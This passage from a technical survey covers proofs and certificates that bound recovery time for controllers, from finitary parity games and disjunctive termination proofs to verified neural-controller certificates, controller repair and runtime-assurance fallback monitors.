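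In *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) study a similar requirement for parity games. In the long run, a lower even priority must follow every odd priority within $b$ steps, for some unknown bound $b$. *Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (2013) describes the same requirement as a response time that must not grow forever from one request to the next.

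In the following game, which is equivalent to one of theirs, a controller can meet the ordinary requirement but not the finitary one. A machine is broken (priority 1), waiting for a part (priority 2) or repaired (priority 0), and the disturbance controls when the part arrives. If the part arrives every time, the machine is repaired infinitely often and the controller wins. If the part never arrives, the controller also wins, because the machine is broken only finitely often and the lowest recurring priority is 2. But the disturbance can make the first wait last one step, the second two steps, and so on without limit.

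This can't happen in games with only two priorities (0 and 1, or 1 and 2). There, the controller can win the finitary version from exactly the states where it can win the ordinary one. But with priorities 1 and 2, the finitary condition doesn't count violations that occur only finitely often, so it sets no deadline for the last one. A designer who needs that deadline has to use the prompt requirement instead.

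Whether waiting time is bounded can also depend on the strategy. In another example, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn consider a server that handles two types of request and allows only one pending request of each type. If it always serves the newest request first, there is no limit on how long an older request of the other type may wait. The server still meets the ordinary requirement, which is only that a type requested infinitely often must be served infinitely often. If it serves the oldest request first, no request waits more than 6 transitions. This is a reason for a controller that repairs faults to repair the oldest one first.

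Finitary parity games can be solved in time $O(n^2 m)$ for $n$ states and $m$ edges, so requiring a bound makes the problem easier than the ordinary parity games of the earlier section. If the controller can bound every response time from the start, it can also keep every response within $n$ steps. *Window Parity Games* (2016) distinguishes requirements where the designer supplies the bound from those where a bound only has to exist. An engineer who already has a deadline needs the version with a supplied bound.

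When several processes share a processor, the scheduler can also invalidate a bound by making one of them wait. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) notes that no prompt guarantee of interest is possible unless the scheduler's delay is bounded. For example, a recovery routine that needs five turns on the processor has no bound in seconds unless something limits the time between turns.

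### Disjunctive proofs and enormous bounds

In 2004, Podelski and Rybalchenko proposed proving termination with several simple ranking functions instead of one complicated one. Suppose a proof tracks two quantities, the excess speed $x$ and the brake temperature $y$, both whole numbers that can't go below zero. Lowering one of them at every step doesn't guarantee termination, because the controller might lower $x$ while $y$ rises, then lower $y$ while $x$ rises, and be back where it started after two steps.

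Their condition therefore requires that, for every pair of moments in a run, however far apart, at least one of the quantities is lower at the later moment. A run that returns to an earlier state breaks this condition. More generally, a proof supplies a finite list of well-founded relations (relations with no infinite decreasing sequence), and every pair of an earlier and a later state must belong to at least one of them.

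The original proof that this works uses Ramsey's theorem. It labels each pair of moments in a run with a quantity that fell between them. If the run were infinite, then by the theorem there would be an infinite set of moments in which every pair had the same label, and that quantity would fall forever. The proof doesn't show how long a run can be. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) recommends disjunctive proofs for programs with complex control flow, where a single ranking function of the usual types may not exist. The running time of such programs is also hard to guess.

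Figueira and colleagues get a bound by replacing Ramsey's theorem with Dickson's lemma. By this lemma, any infinite sequence of $k$-tuples of nonnegative integers contains a tuple that is at least as large in every component as an earlier one. (An ordering in which every infinite sequence has such a pair is called a well-quasi-order.) The quantities in a disjunctive proof never produce such a pair, so the run must be finite, and its length depends on how quickly the quantities can grow.

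They measure the bounds with a hierarchy of functions:

$$F_0(x) = x + 1, \qquad F_{n+1}(x) = F_n \text{ applied } x+1 \text{ times to } x.$$

$F_1(3) = 7$ and $F_2(3) = 63$, but $F_3(3)$ has more than $10^{20}$ digits. For a loop with linear updates and a disjunctive proof that uses $k$ linear ranking functions, the number of passes grows no faster than the functions at level $k+1$. If $k$ isn't fixed in advance, the bound grows like Ackermann's function, which outgrows every level of the hierarchy.

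Two small programs show how much the gap between such bounds and the true running time can vary. The first, from Podelski and Rybalchenko, is a loop that replaces $(a, b)$ with either $(a-1, a)$ or $(b-2, a+1)$ while $a > 0$ and $b > 1$. The general theorem places its running time at level 2, which contains functions such as $2^{2^x}$. Figueira and colleagues call this "a very coarse bound". Working through the possible choices shows that the loop runs at most $2\max(a, b)$ times, and at most 18 times from $(10, 10)$.

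The other program, which is theirs, has two counters, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a third number $c$ that starts at 1 and doubles on every pass. Each pass either lowers $a_2$ by 1, or lowers $a_1$ by 1 and resets $a_2$ to the new value of $c$. The loop stops when either counter reaches zero. If both counters start at 3, the loop can run 2,059 times. If both start at 4, the possible number of passes has more than 300,000 digits. The enormous bound is justified here because the program can run that long, so no better proof would produce a usable deadline.

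In *Reverse Mathematical Bounds for the Termination Theorem*, Steila and Yokoyama (2015) work out how weak a form of Ramsey's theorem is enough for the original argument and use this to extract a bound. If a disjunctive proof uses $k$ relations and $F_h$ bounds each one, then $F_{k+h+5}$ bounds the whole program. For two relations with linear bounds, the bound is $F_8$. *Proving termination with transition invariants of height omega* (2014) likewise shows how to compute the number of steps from the starting state when each relation has whole-number ranks. These proofs therefore belong to the third class, even though many of the numbers are too large to write down.

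Researchers have since extended the method to controllers. Closure certificates express the condition on pairs of moments as a function of two states, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) recounts. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) uses them to design a controller along with its proof. When no single function of the chosen form works, *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) combines several: the first covers pairs one step apart, the next covers pairs two steps apart, and so on. It uses them to prove persistence, the requirement that the system eventually stays in a set for good. The three-state example shows that a system can meet that requirement without any deadline.

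### How the choice of certificate changes the number

For the controller that halves the excess speed, taking the logarithm of $V$ reduced the bound from 80 steps to six. The same change explains the two figures in the table for $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$. With $V = x$, a step from just above 1 removes slightly more than 0.1, so the bound starting from $x = 100$ is $100/0.1 = 1{,}000$ steps.

With $V = \ln x$, the bound is $\ln 100/\ln(1/0.9) \approx 43.7$, which rounds up to 44 steps. This bound is exact, because $x$ is about 1.08 after 43 steps and 0.97 after 44.

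A designer who can't find the right transformation can keep $V = x$ and let the required decrease depend on the state. Suppose each step from outside the target set lowers $V$ by at least $\delta(V)$, where $\delta$ is positive and doesn't get smaller as $V$ grows, and the target set contains every state with $V \le c$. Then recovery takes at most

$$\left\lceil \int_c^{V(x_0)} \frac{dv}{\delta(v)} \right\rceil$$

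steps, because each step outside the target set uses up at least 1 of the integral. With $\delta(v) = 0.1v$, the integral is $10 \ln 100 \approx 46.05$, so the bound is 47 steps.

Even a crude version of this, with just two bands, reduces the bound from 1,000 steps to 180. Above 10, each step removes at least 1, so getting from 100 to 10 takes at most 90 steps. Between 10 and 1, each step removes at least 0.1, so that part also takes at most 90.

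The same approach improves the bound for the loop from Li and colleagues that replaces $x$ by $x - y$ and then $y$ by $y + 1$. From $x = 10$ and $y = -100$, the loop runs 202 times, but the lexicographic ranking gave a bound of 511,171. They also describe a multiphase ranking function for it, $(-y, x)$, in which the first component falls until it is negative and then the second falls. The first phase lasts 101 passes and leaves $x$ at 5,060. After that, $x$ falls by at least 1 per pass, so the total is at most 5,161. If we also include in the proof that $x$ falls by 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, the second phase takes 101 passes and the bound is exactly 202.

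Even a good certificate may overstate the worst-case recovery time. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026) reviews controllers that guarantee a settling time in advance, some of them from any starting state. For its benchmark, a standard certificate gives a time $4/\pi$ times the true worst case, or about 27% too long. The system $\dot{x} = -\sqrt{x} - x\sqrt{x}$ shows how such a gap can arise. A simple proof uses only the larger term, which is $x\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is above 1 and $\sqrt{x}$ when it is below 1. This gives a bound of 2 time units for each range, or 4 in total. Using both terms gives a time of $2\arctan\sqrt{x_0}$, which is less than $\pi$ for every starting state $x_0$.

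The better bound can also be loose for a particular run. From $x_0 = 4$, this system recovers in about 2.2 time units, and its recovery time approaches $\pi$ only as the starting state goes to infinity. An engineer who knows how large a violation can be should therefore ask for a bound that depends on the starting state.

### Decrease over several steps

A certificate may fail because it requires progress at every step. Suppose the slope usually adds 0 or 1 units of speed but can add 3 at most once in any three consecutive steps, and the controller still removes 2 per step. A steep stretch raises the excess by 1, so $V = x$ doesn't satisfy the ordinary condition. But any three consecutive steps above the limit lower the excess by at least 1, since the two other steps each remove at least 1. From $x = 10$, recovery takes at most 30 steps. This bound is exact, because a steep stretch at the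 start of every group of three keeps the vehicle over the limit until step 30.

Looking several steps ahead can also tighten an existing bound. If a controller removes 1 unit and 3 units on alternate steps, the smallest single-step decrease is 1, which gives a bound of 100 steps from $x = 100$. Any two consecutive steps remove 4, which gives a bound of 50 steps. For $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$ with $V = x$, however, looking ten steps ahead worsens the bound to about 1,540 steps, because ten steps from just above 1 remove only about 0.65. The method helps when slow steps can't follow one another, but in this second system the slowest steps all come together at the end.

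### Computing the worst-case time directly

In a finite model, an engineer can skip the certificate and compute the worst-case time directly. If the controller has choices to make, attractor ranks give this time. If the controller is fixed, the worst-case time is the length of the longest path to the target set, which a program can find in time proportional to the number of edges. If the disturbances are random, the engineer can find the expected times by solving a system of linear equations.

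For prompt requirements, the colouring method gives a deadline within a factor of two of the best possible. The method fixes the length of every block at $k$ and looks for the smallest $k$ that works. If the best possible deadline is $k^*$, blocks of length $k^*$ work, so the smallest $k$ is at most $k^*$. The resulting controller keeps every wait to at most $2k$, and so to at most $2k^*$. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) studies how quickly an algorithm can find such an approximation. Deciding whether a suitable controller exists at all also takes doubly exponential time.

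Models with real-valued states rarely allow an exact calculation, but simulations can limit how much a certificate might overestimate the recovery time. If one allowed run takes 202 steps, no valid bound is below 202, so a certificate that gives 5,161 is at most about 26 times too large. A better controller might still recover faster. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* distinguishes the shortest time the physical system allows, the shortest time a given type of controller can achieve, and the time a particular proof certifies. If the certified time exceeds a deadline, the designer needs to know which of these times is too long, because a better proof can reduce only the last one.

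### The value of an existence result

A recovery proof that gives no time bound still rules out permanent failure. If a vehicle's controller has a state in which it waits forever for a dead sensor, an attempt to prove eventual recovery will fail, and the designer will find a problem that an hour-long test could have missed.

There are also good reasons to leave the number out early in a design. Kupferman and colleagues observe that the deadline may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, and may change whenever the system does. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn point out that "eventually" doesn't depend on how finely the model divides time, whereas a deadline of 44 steps has to change if a step shrinks from 10 milliseconds to 1. They still consider an elevator controller whose response time grows without bound to be "utterly unsatisfactory". Kupferman and colleagues are also troubled that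 designers tend to read "eventually" as if it meant "within some deadline".

Proving that a uniform bound exists is more useful than proving eventual recovery, because it guarantees that a search for the bound will end. A designer can check whether the system always recovers within 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on until a check succeeds, then repeatedly halve the remaining range to find the smallest bound. For $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$ from 100, this takes seven checks to reach 64 and five more to find 44. Without the existence proof, a designer whose checks have failed up to 1,024 steps can't tell whether 2,048 will work or whether every deadline will fail. In the three-state system of Kupferman and colleagues, every run eventually stays compliant, but this search would never end.

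## Training and checking certificates for neural controllers

Attractor computation and template searches rarely work for a controller that contains a neural network, because its inputs are usually real numbers and its thousands of weights make the closed loop too complicated. Researchers therefore train a second neural network as the certificate and check it with a separate program.

### The learner-verifier loop

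A learner adjusts the weights of a candidate function $V$ until it satisfies the certificate's conditions on a set of training states. A verifier then searches for any state where the conditions fail, including states outside the training set. If it finds any, the learner adds these counterexamples to its training set and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists or when time runs out. A timeout, like any failed search for a certificate, doesn't show that the controller is bad.

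The speeding vehicle shows why passing tests on samples does not prove a certificate valid. As before, the controller removes 2 units of speed per step, and the slope adds 1 unit with probability 0.7 or 3 with probability 0.3, but speeds can now be fractional. The candidate $V(x) = \max(x, 0)$ falls by 0.4 on average at every whole-number excess $x$. At $x = 0.2$, however, the next excess is $-0.8$ or $1.2$, so the average next value of $V$ is $0.3 \cdot 1.2 = 0.36$, which is higher than the current value, $V(0.2) = 0.2$.

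The candidate is therefore not a ranking supermartingale. An engineer who trusted it would calculate an expected recovery time of $0.2/0.4$, or half a step, from $x = 0.2$. Testing only at whole-number speeds would never reveal the mistake. Random testing would find it quickly here, because $V$ rises everywhere between 0 and about 0.43. In a system with more variables, the bad region can be so small that millions of samples miss it.

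With $x = 0.2$ in the training data, the learner has to change $V$. The function $V(x) = \max(x + 1, 0)$ works. A single step lowers the excess $x$ by at most 1, so $x + 1$ stays positive after any step that starts above the limit. The average fall in $V$ is therefore exactly 0.4 at every speed above the limit.

Lechner and colleagues train their ranking supermartingales by sampling. For each training state, the learner draws several random disturbances and averages $V$ over the resulting next states. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is positive wherever this average is not far enough below $V$ at the training state. When the verifier rejects a state, the learner draws more next states for it. Sampling is good enough for training, but the verifier can't rely on it, because a sample's average may by chance be lower than the true average.

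### From a grid of states to every state

Lechner and colleagues' verifier checks a finite grid of states, chosen so that every relevant state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. It extends the result to the states in between using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, moving the state by $\tau$ changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$.

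Let $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the constants for the system and the controller. Moving the state by $\tau$ changes the controller's action by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$, and the next value of $V$ by at most $L_V$ times that. The current value of $V$ may also change by $L_V\tau$. The verifier therefore requires an extra margin at each grid point $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

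If every grid point passes, $V$ falls on average by at least $\varepsilon$ at every state the grid covers. Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest amount by which the average fall at any grid point exceeds the margin.

A coarse grid can therefore prove recovery but give a loose bound on the recovery time. For the vehicle with $V(x) = \max(x+1, 0)$, both $V$ and the next excess change by 1 unit per unit of speed, so the margin is $2\tau$. With grid points 0.2 apart, $\tau$ is 0.1 and the certified fall is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The bound on the expected recovery time from $x = 10$ is then $11/0.2 = 55$ steps. With points 0.02 apart, it is 29 steps, close to the 27.5 that this $V$ would give with no margin. If the points are 0.4 or more apart, the check rejects this certificate even though it is valid.

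The verifier also has to bound the average on the left of the inequality, because the average of a neural network's output has no simple formula. It divides the possible disturbances into cells and finds an upper bound on $V$ for each cell using interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0, 2a - b)$ outputs something between 0 and 2. The computed range always contains the true value, but it can be too wide because the method ignores how quantities are related. It gives $a - a$, which is always 0, a range from $-1$ to 1.

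Smaller cells give a tighter bound on the average. Suppose the disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and raises $V$ by its own size. The true average rise is 0.5, and the bound is 1 with one cell, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. Lechner and colleagues compared their bounds at 100 random states of a pendulum with averages over 1,000 sampled next states, and found that a modest number of cells already gave a tight bound.

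### The two-dimensional experiments of 2021

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a limited control input and on an inverted pendulum that the controller has to keep upright. Each system had two state variables, which for the pendulum were its angle and angular velocity, and random noise disturbed both systems at every step. The controllers had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the certificates had one layer of 128.

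The task was to return to the region where the absolute values of the two variables add up to at most 0.2, starting from any state where they add up to at most 0.5.

| System | Grid distance $\tau$ | Loop iterations | Total runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.002 | 4 | 559 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.01 | 2 | 176 seconds |

Both proofs show that the system reaches the inner region with probability 1. For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues also computed $\varepsilon$ and drew contour lines of the resulting time bounds. The bound on the expected time is $V(x)/\varepsilon$, so its contours are level curves of the trained network $V$ and need not follow the true recovery times closely.

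The main text of the paper doesn't compare the contours with recovery times measured in simulation. The certified bound might be twice the average recovery time or a thousand times as long. Simulating the pendulum from a few hundred starting states would give an estimate of this ratio and take little computation compared with the proof.

### Why the cost grows with dimension

In two dimensions, a grid with $\tau = 0.002$ needs at least 52,500 points to cover the region between 0.2 and 0.5. This is the region's area divided by the area one point can cover. The same calculation for more state variables gives the following minimums.

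| State variables | $\tau = 0.01$ | $\tau = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 | 52,500 |
| 4 | 6.1 million | 3.8 billion |
| 6 | 16 billion | 240 trillion |

If each check took a microsecond, the finer grid would take about an hour with four variables and nearly eight years with six. Lechner and colleagues say this exponential growth is the main limitation of their method, and suggest using a fine grid only where it is needed.

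Loose Lipschitz constants make the problem worse. The usual way to bound a network's constant is to multiply the bounds for its layers, which can overestimate how fast the whole network changes. For example, a network that computes $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which equals $|x|$, has a slope of at most 1, but the product is 2 in the norm used here. Doubling the constant means halving $\tau$, which multiplies the number of points by 4 with two variables and by 64 with six. Lechner and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that keeps the certificate's constant small, and they train the controllers with a similar penalty.

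Certificates that limit the chance of entering a forbidden region are hard to check on a grid because they have to be steep. The function $2^x$, used earlier to show that the vehicle rarely reaches $x = 20$ before recovering, has a slope of about 727,000 at $x = 20$. Near $x = 0$ it falls by only about 0.05 per step on average, so a grid check with a single Lipschitz constant would need about 290 million points for this one variable.

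The logarithm of the same function is a straight line with slope 0.69. A step multiplies the average of $2^x$ by 0.95, and the verifier can check this factor using the Lipschitz constant of the logarithm. The allowed grid distance is then

$$\tau < \frac{\ln(1/0.95)}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.037,$$

so about 270 points are enough. This is the idea behind the logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues, where the network represents the logarithm of the certificate. If the verifier records the factor it has proved, the bound for geometric decay also limits the chance that the vehicle is still between the limit and the forbidden region after a given number of steps. The saving doesn't remove the exponential growth with dimension, since the grid still has to fill the state space.

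### Checking one step with a solver

A solver that can analyze the networks directly doesn't need a grid. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a required condition on its outputs. It either finds an input that meets the first condition but violates the second, or proves that none exists. For networks of piecewise linear units, this problem is NP-complete. A unit that computes $\max(0, z)$ is either on or off, so $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations, and the difficulty depends mainly on the number of units rather than the number of state variables.

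In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used such verifiers on a simulated spacecraft that has to reach a goal without entering unsafe states. The spacecraft's state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Checking 850 steps of flight directly would require 850 copies of the controller in one query, whereas with a certificate the verifier only has to check a single step.

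The certificate $V$ works like a reach-avoid supermartingale without the randomness. It is at most $\beta$ at every initial state and above $\beta$ at every unsafe state, and each step from a non-goal state with $V \le \beta$ lowers it by at least $\varepsilon$. If $V$ also has a lower bound, every run from an initial state reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state.

Training such a network from scratch is difficult because its random initial weights may give goal states a high value, so that $V$ seems to rise just as the spacecraft arrives. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by filtering. Their program returns a fixed low value for goal states and a fixed high value for unsafe states, and uses the network only for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so the verifier has less to check.

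They also compose certificates by training several separately on parts of a large problem and verifying that they fit together. They used these techniques to verify that the spacecraft eventually reaches its destination and never breaks a nonlinear limit on its velocity.

Their theorem guarantees eventual arrival but states no time. An engineer can get one with an extra query that finds a lower bound $V_{\min}$ on the certificate outside the goal. The filtered check doesn't require $V$ to fall on the step that enters the goal, so the number of steps is at most

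$$\frac{\beta - V_{\min}}{\varepsilon} + 1.$$

For example, with $\beta = 5$, $V_{\min} = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, arrival takes at most 501 steps. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the certificate easier to train but raises this bound. The spacecraft starts in a safe state, so the bound would apply to arrival rather than to recovery after a violation.

### Neural ranking functions for hardware

Digital circuits have finitely many states, though often far too many to list. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trained ranking functions to prove temporal requirements of circuits, such as that a buffer becomes full again and again. The method combines the circuit with an automaton that recognises violations. At any moment, the automaton can switch to a state where it keeps running only while the buffer is not full. The ranking function must fall at every clock cycle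 after the switch. Since it can't fall forever, the buffer must eventually become full again.

After training, Giacobbe and colleagues convert the network to whole-number arithmetic and give an SMT solver a question about a single clock cycle. The networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons. On 194 tasks from ten circuit designs, with five hours allowed for each, the results were:

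| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural ranking functions | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

Only four tasks required retraining after a counterexample. Checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks. All ten tasks from one design, a video controller, failed because training got stuck before the network satisfied the conditions on the training data. The commercial tool completed all ten, so trained certificates do not replace older methods in every case.

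The paper reports no recovery times, but one can be calculated from its worked example. A counter in the buffer controller climbs from 0 to 7, when the buffer is full, then goes back down to 0 before climbing again. Just after the buffer stops being full, the ranking value is 14. It falls by 1 per clock cycle and reaches 1 when the buffer is next full, so the wait is exactly 13 cycles.

Getting a useful time bound from the larger examples would take more care. Converting to whole numbers multiplies the network's values by a power of two, but the solver still checks only for a fall of 1. The bound may be too large by that factor unless the solver also proves a fall scaled up to match. For more complicated requirements, the value limits how many times the automaton visits certain states, but not necessarily the time between visits.

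### Certificates from reinforcement learning

Abate and colleagues derive certificates from expected discounted rewards. Many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate these rewards, as a value function, while training the controller, which could remove the need for a separate search for a certificate.

They propose two rewards. The one described earlier requires knowing the sets of states that the controller never leaves, while the other requires only the specification. Their theory covers continuous states, but their experiments are still far from a large neural controller, because they used a finite grid world and computed the value functions exactly by solving a system of equations.

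A trained value function will contain errors, and even small ones can invalidate it as a certificate. If its error is at most $\eta$ at every state, the average fall can shrink by up to $2\eta$. In the earlier example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 25$, the guaranteed fall is about 0.008 and the certificate can be as high as 10, so the error would have to stay below 0.004 everywhere, or 0.04% of the range. Where the condition only requires that the certificate not rise, even a smaller error can break it. A learned value function may be a good first candidate for the learner-verifier loop, but it would still have to pass the verifier.

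### Repairing a controller that fails the check

When verification fails because of the controller, a better certificate won't help, and retraining the controller may fix one failure but create another. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead change the controller's action only in the parts of the state space that cause the failures.

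These controllers are trained networks that convert exactly into Boolean circuits. The circuit rounds its inputs, which divides the state space into finitely many cells with one action each. Starting from boxes that cover the initial states, the verifier computes boxes that contain every possible next state, then repeats this for each later step. If a box reaches the unsafe region, the program looks for a different action. If no action works, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps. If that fails, it goes back another step and looks for one that keeps the system safe for three, and so on. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all these constraints.

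In their cruise-control benchmark, the program may have to go back and repair an earlier action, because a collision can become unavoidable before the cars touch. A car can brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, which is unrealistically strong. If it is closing on the car ahead at 20 metres per second, it needs 2 metres to match speeds. If only 1.9 metres remain, a tenth of a second of full braking leaves a gap of 0.4 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second. Matching speeds would then take another 0.5 metres, so the cars will collide.

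Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control circuits, each with two layers of 128 lookup tables. Before repair, between 12% and 33% of 1,000 simulated runs per controller ended in a collision. After repair, the verifier proved all five safe for all time, because the boxes eventually stopped covering new states. The initial states covered about 96% of the region from which the car could still avoid a crash. With gaps of up to 100 metres, repair and verification took about 2 seconds if the program was given the states from which a crash was unavoidable, and about 19 seconds if it had to find them.

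Fine-tuning did worse than targeted repair on the same problem. Without advance knowledge of the safe region, all five controllers still had collisions in simulation after another 200,000 training steps. Supervised retraining with the known safe region produced verified controllers, but it changed the output on 97% of states with one verifier and 48% with another. Targeted repairs that used the same knowledge changed the output on about 8%.

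The two other benchmarks have four state variables. In one, a car must steer around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The program repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the simulated runs almost never visited. The repaired controller passes the check. The verifier may have found a rare failure that simulation missed, or it may have raised a false alarm because its boxes were too large.

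The other benchmark is a spacecraft-docking problem that uses the reach-avoid property from Mandal and colleagues. The spacecraft starts 70 to 120 metres from the dock in each direction and must obey a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. The least safe one obeyed the limit in only 76% of simulated runs before repair. The repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

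Kresse and colleagues' docking theorem guarantees safety until the spacecraft docks, so by itself it would allow a spacecraft that hovers safely and never arrives. But their computation ran for more than 850 one-second steps, until all of the boxes had entered the docking region. Because the boxes contain every possible run, the step at which the last box entered is also an upper bound on the docking time, though they don't present it as one. If that step came soon after step 850, the bound is a little over 14 minutes. The cruise-control result contains no such bound, because it proves only that the car never crashes.

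### Recovery times and the largest certified systems

| Study | Largest system tested | Proven result | Time guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | 2 variables, random noise | Arrival with probability 1 | Expected time, plotted for the pendulum |
| Mandal and colleagues | 4 variables, no disturbance | Safe eventual arrival | None stated, but computable |
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Finite circuits | Temporal requirements | None stated, sometimes readable from the ranking |
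| Abate and colleagues | Finite grid world, random moves | Temporal requirements with probability 1 | None stated |
| Kresse and colleagues | 4 variables, no disturbance | Safety for all time or until docking | None stated, but implied for docking |

The largest continuous systems in these experiments have four state variables. Even systems of this size were hard to certify until recently. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entrant in a 2025 verification competition certified the docking benchmark from its full set of initial states, although the task required safety for only 40 steps. They call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

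The number of variables is only a rough measure of difficulty. The computation required grows with the number of variables for a grid, with the number of neurons for a solver, and with the length of the run and the number of boxes for step-by-step propagation. A method that handles a four-variable spacecraft with a small network might therefore fail on a two-variable pendulum with a large one.

Moving from two variables to four also meant leaving out disturbances. The spacecraft and car models are deterministic, so their proofs don't cover a gust of wind or a thruster error. Among the continuous systems here, only the pendulum has a reported certified time under disturbances, and that time is an average over noise with a known distribution. None of these experiments gives a worst-case recovery time for a neural controller that holds for every disturbance in a set.

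## Verified fallback controllers and the return to learned control

A designer who can't certify a neural controller can pair it with a simpler, verified fallback controller. The learned controller runs until a monitor detects that the state is too risky and switches control to the fallback. Only the fallback needs a recovery proof, so the learned controller can be too large or opaque to verify. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan introduced this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture, for safely upgrading control software while it runs. Later versions are called runtime assurance.

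### Handing over in time

Suppose a neural network drives the vehicle from the earlier sections and can raise its speed by at most 3 units per step, slope included. The fallback removes 2 units per step, while the slope adds 0 or 1. The monitor lets the network act only when $x \le -3$ and uses the fallback otherwise. One step of the network can then take the vehicle to $x = 0$ at most, which is still legal. From there the fallback lowers $x$ by at least 1 per step, so the vehicle is back at or below $-3$ within three steps, whatever the network has learned.

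The proof depends on the sampling interval because the only fact it uses about the network is how much the network can change the speed between checks. If the monitor checked only every second step, the network could add 6 units between checks and take the vehicle 3 units over the limit.

### Recovery within t ticks

Nigam and Talcott (2023) automate recoverability proofs for road vehicles in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*. Their monitor checks the state once per tick and assigns it one of four risk levels: safer, safe, unsafe or bad. The learned controller drives while the level is "safer". When the level drops to "safe", the fallback takes over and must restore "safer" without letting the system become "bad".

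In their main example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 metres per second. The level depends on the car's margin, which is its distance from the crossing minus the distance it needs for an emergency stop. In one version, "safer" requires a margin of at least 3 seconds of travel at the current speed, "safe" at least 2 and "unsafe" at least 1. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at top speed needs 6.25 metres to stop, which gives these levels:

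| Level at 10 metres per second | Distance from the crossing |
|---|---|
| Safer | 36.25 m or more |
| Safe | 26.25 to 36.25 m |
| Unsafe | 16.25 to 26.25 m |
| Bad | less than 16.25 m |

Nigam and Talcott call a system recoverable for a number $t$ if it never becomes "bad" and if, $t$ ticks after any state at the level "safe", it is at "safer" or better. The definition covers runs of any length, so a tool can't check them all one by one. Their main theorem is that checking runs of $t$ ticks that start at "safe" is enough, because a longer run alternates between normal driving and recoveries, and each recovery begins in a state that the short runs already cover.

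The theorem needs two conditions on the length of a tick. First, the system must never go from above "safe" to below it in a single tick, because the monitor would miss the moment to hand over. Second, the system must not become "bad" unnoticed between checks. In the weakest of three versions of this condition, if the system is above "unsafe" at two consecutive checks, it can't have been "bad" in between.

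To prove recoverability, their tool generates possible runs with symbols in place of numbers, and the SMT solver Z3 searches for values that break the requirement. With ticks of 0.1 seconds, the tool found a counterexample for $t = 4$ in 27 seconds and proved recoverability for $t = 5$ in about ten minutes. The fallback therefore restores "safer" within half a second.

Four ticks are too few because the car cannot slow down enough in that time. Under full braking, the car's distance from the crossing and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so the margin stays constant. In the worst case, the car starts at 10 metres per second with a margin of 20 metres. It would take 3 seconds to cover that margin at 6.7 metres per second, and braking to that speed takes 0.42 seconds, or five ticks. If "safer" required 5 seconds instead of 3, the car would have to slow to 4 metres per second,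 which takes 0.75 seconds, or eight ticks. The tool rejected $t = 5$ for that version.

The first definition of the levels failed because the distances between them shrink to nothing as the speed approaches zero. The tool found a counterexample with a very slow car about half a metre from the crossing. Nigam and Talcott fixed this by also counting a car as "safer" if it is slow enough or far enough away. They then added sensor errors to the pedestrian's position, in proportion to the distance from the car. The five-tick guarantee held with errors of up to 10% or 12.5% but failed at 33% and 50%.

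Results for one car following another depended on how hard the leading car might brake. If it brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared, the following car recovers within two ticks. When the limit was 5 metres per second squared, only a fallback that always makes an emergency stop passed the two-tick test. The tool also timed out before proving that the ticks were short enough for this case, so the theorem doesn't extend that result to longer runs.

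### Recovery after a transient fault

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) places a verified timed shield between the controller and its surroundings, the same position as a program that checks an AI agent's tool calls before they run. The shield forwards the controller's outputs as long as they are correct and replaces them when they would break a timed specification. No violation reaches the surroundings, even during recovery. Recovery time here is the time until the shield can stop correcting outputs and return full control to the controller.

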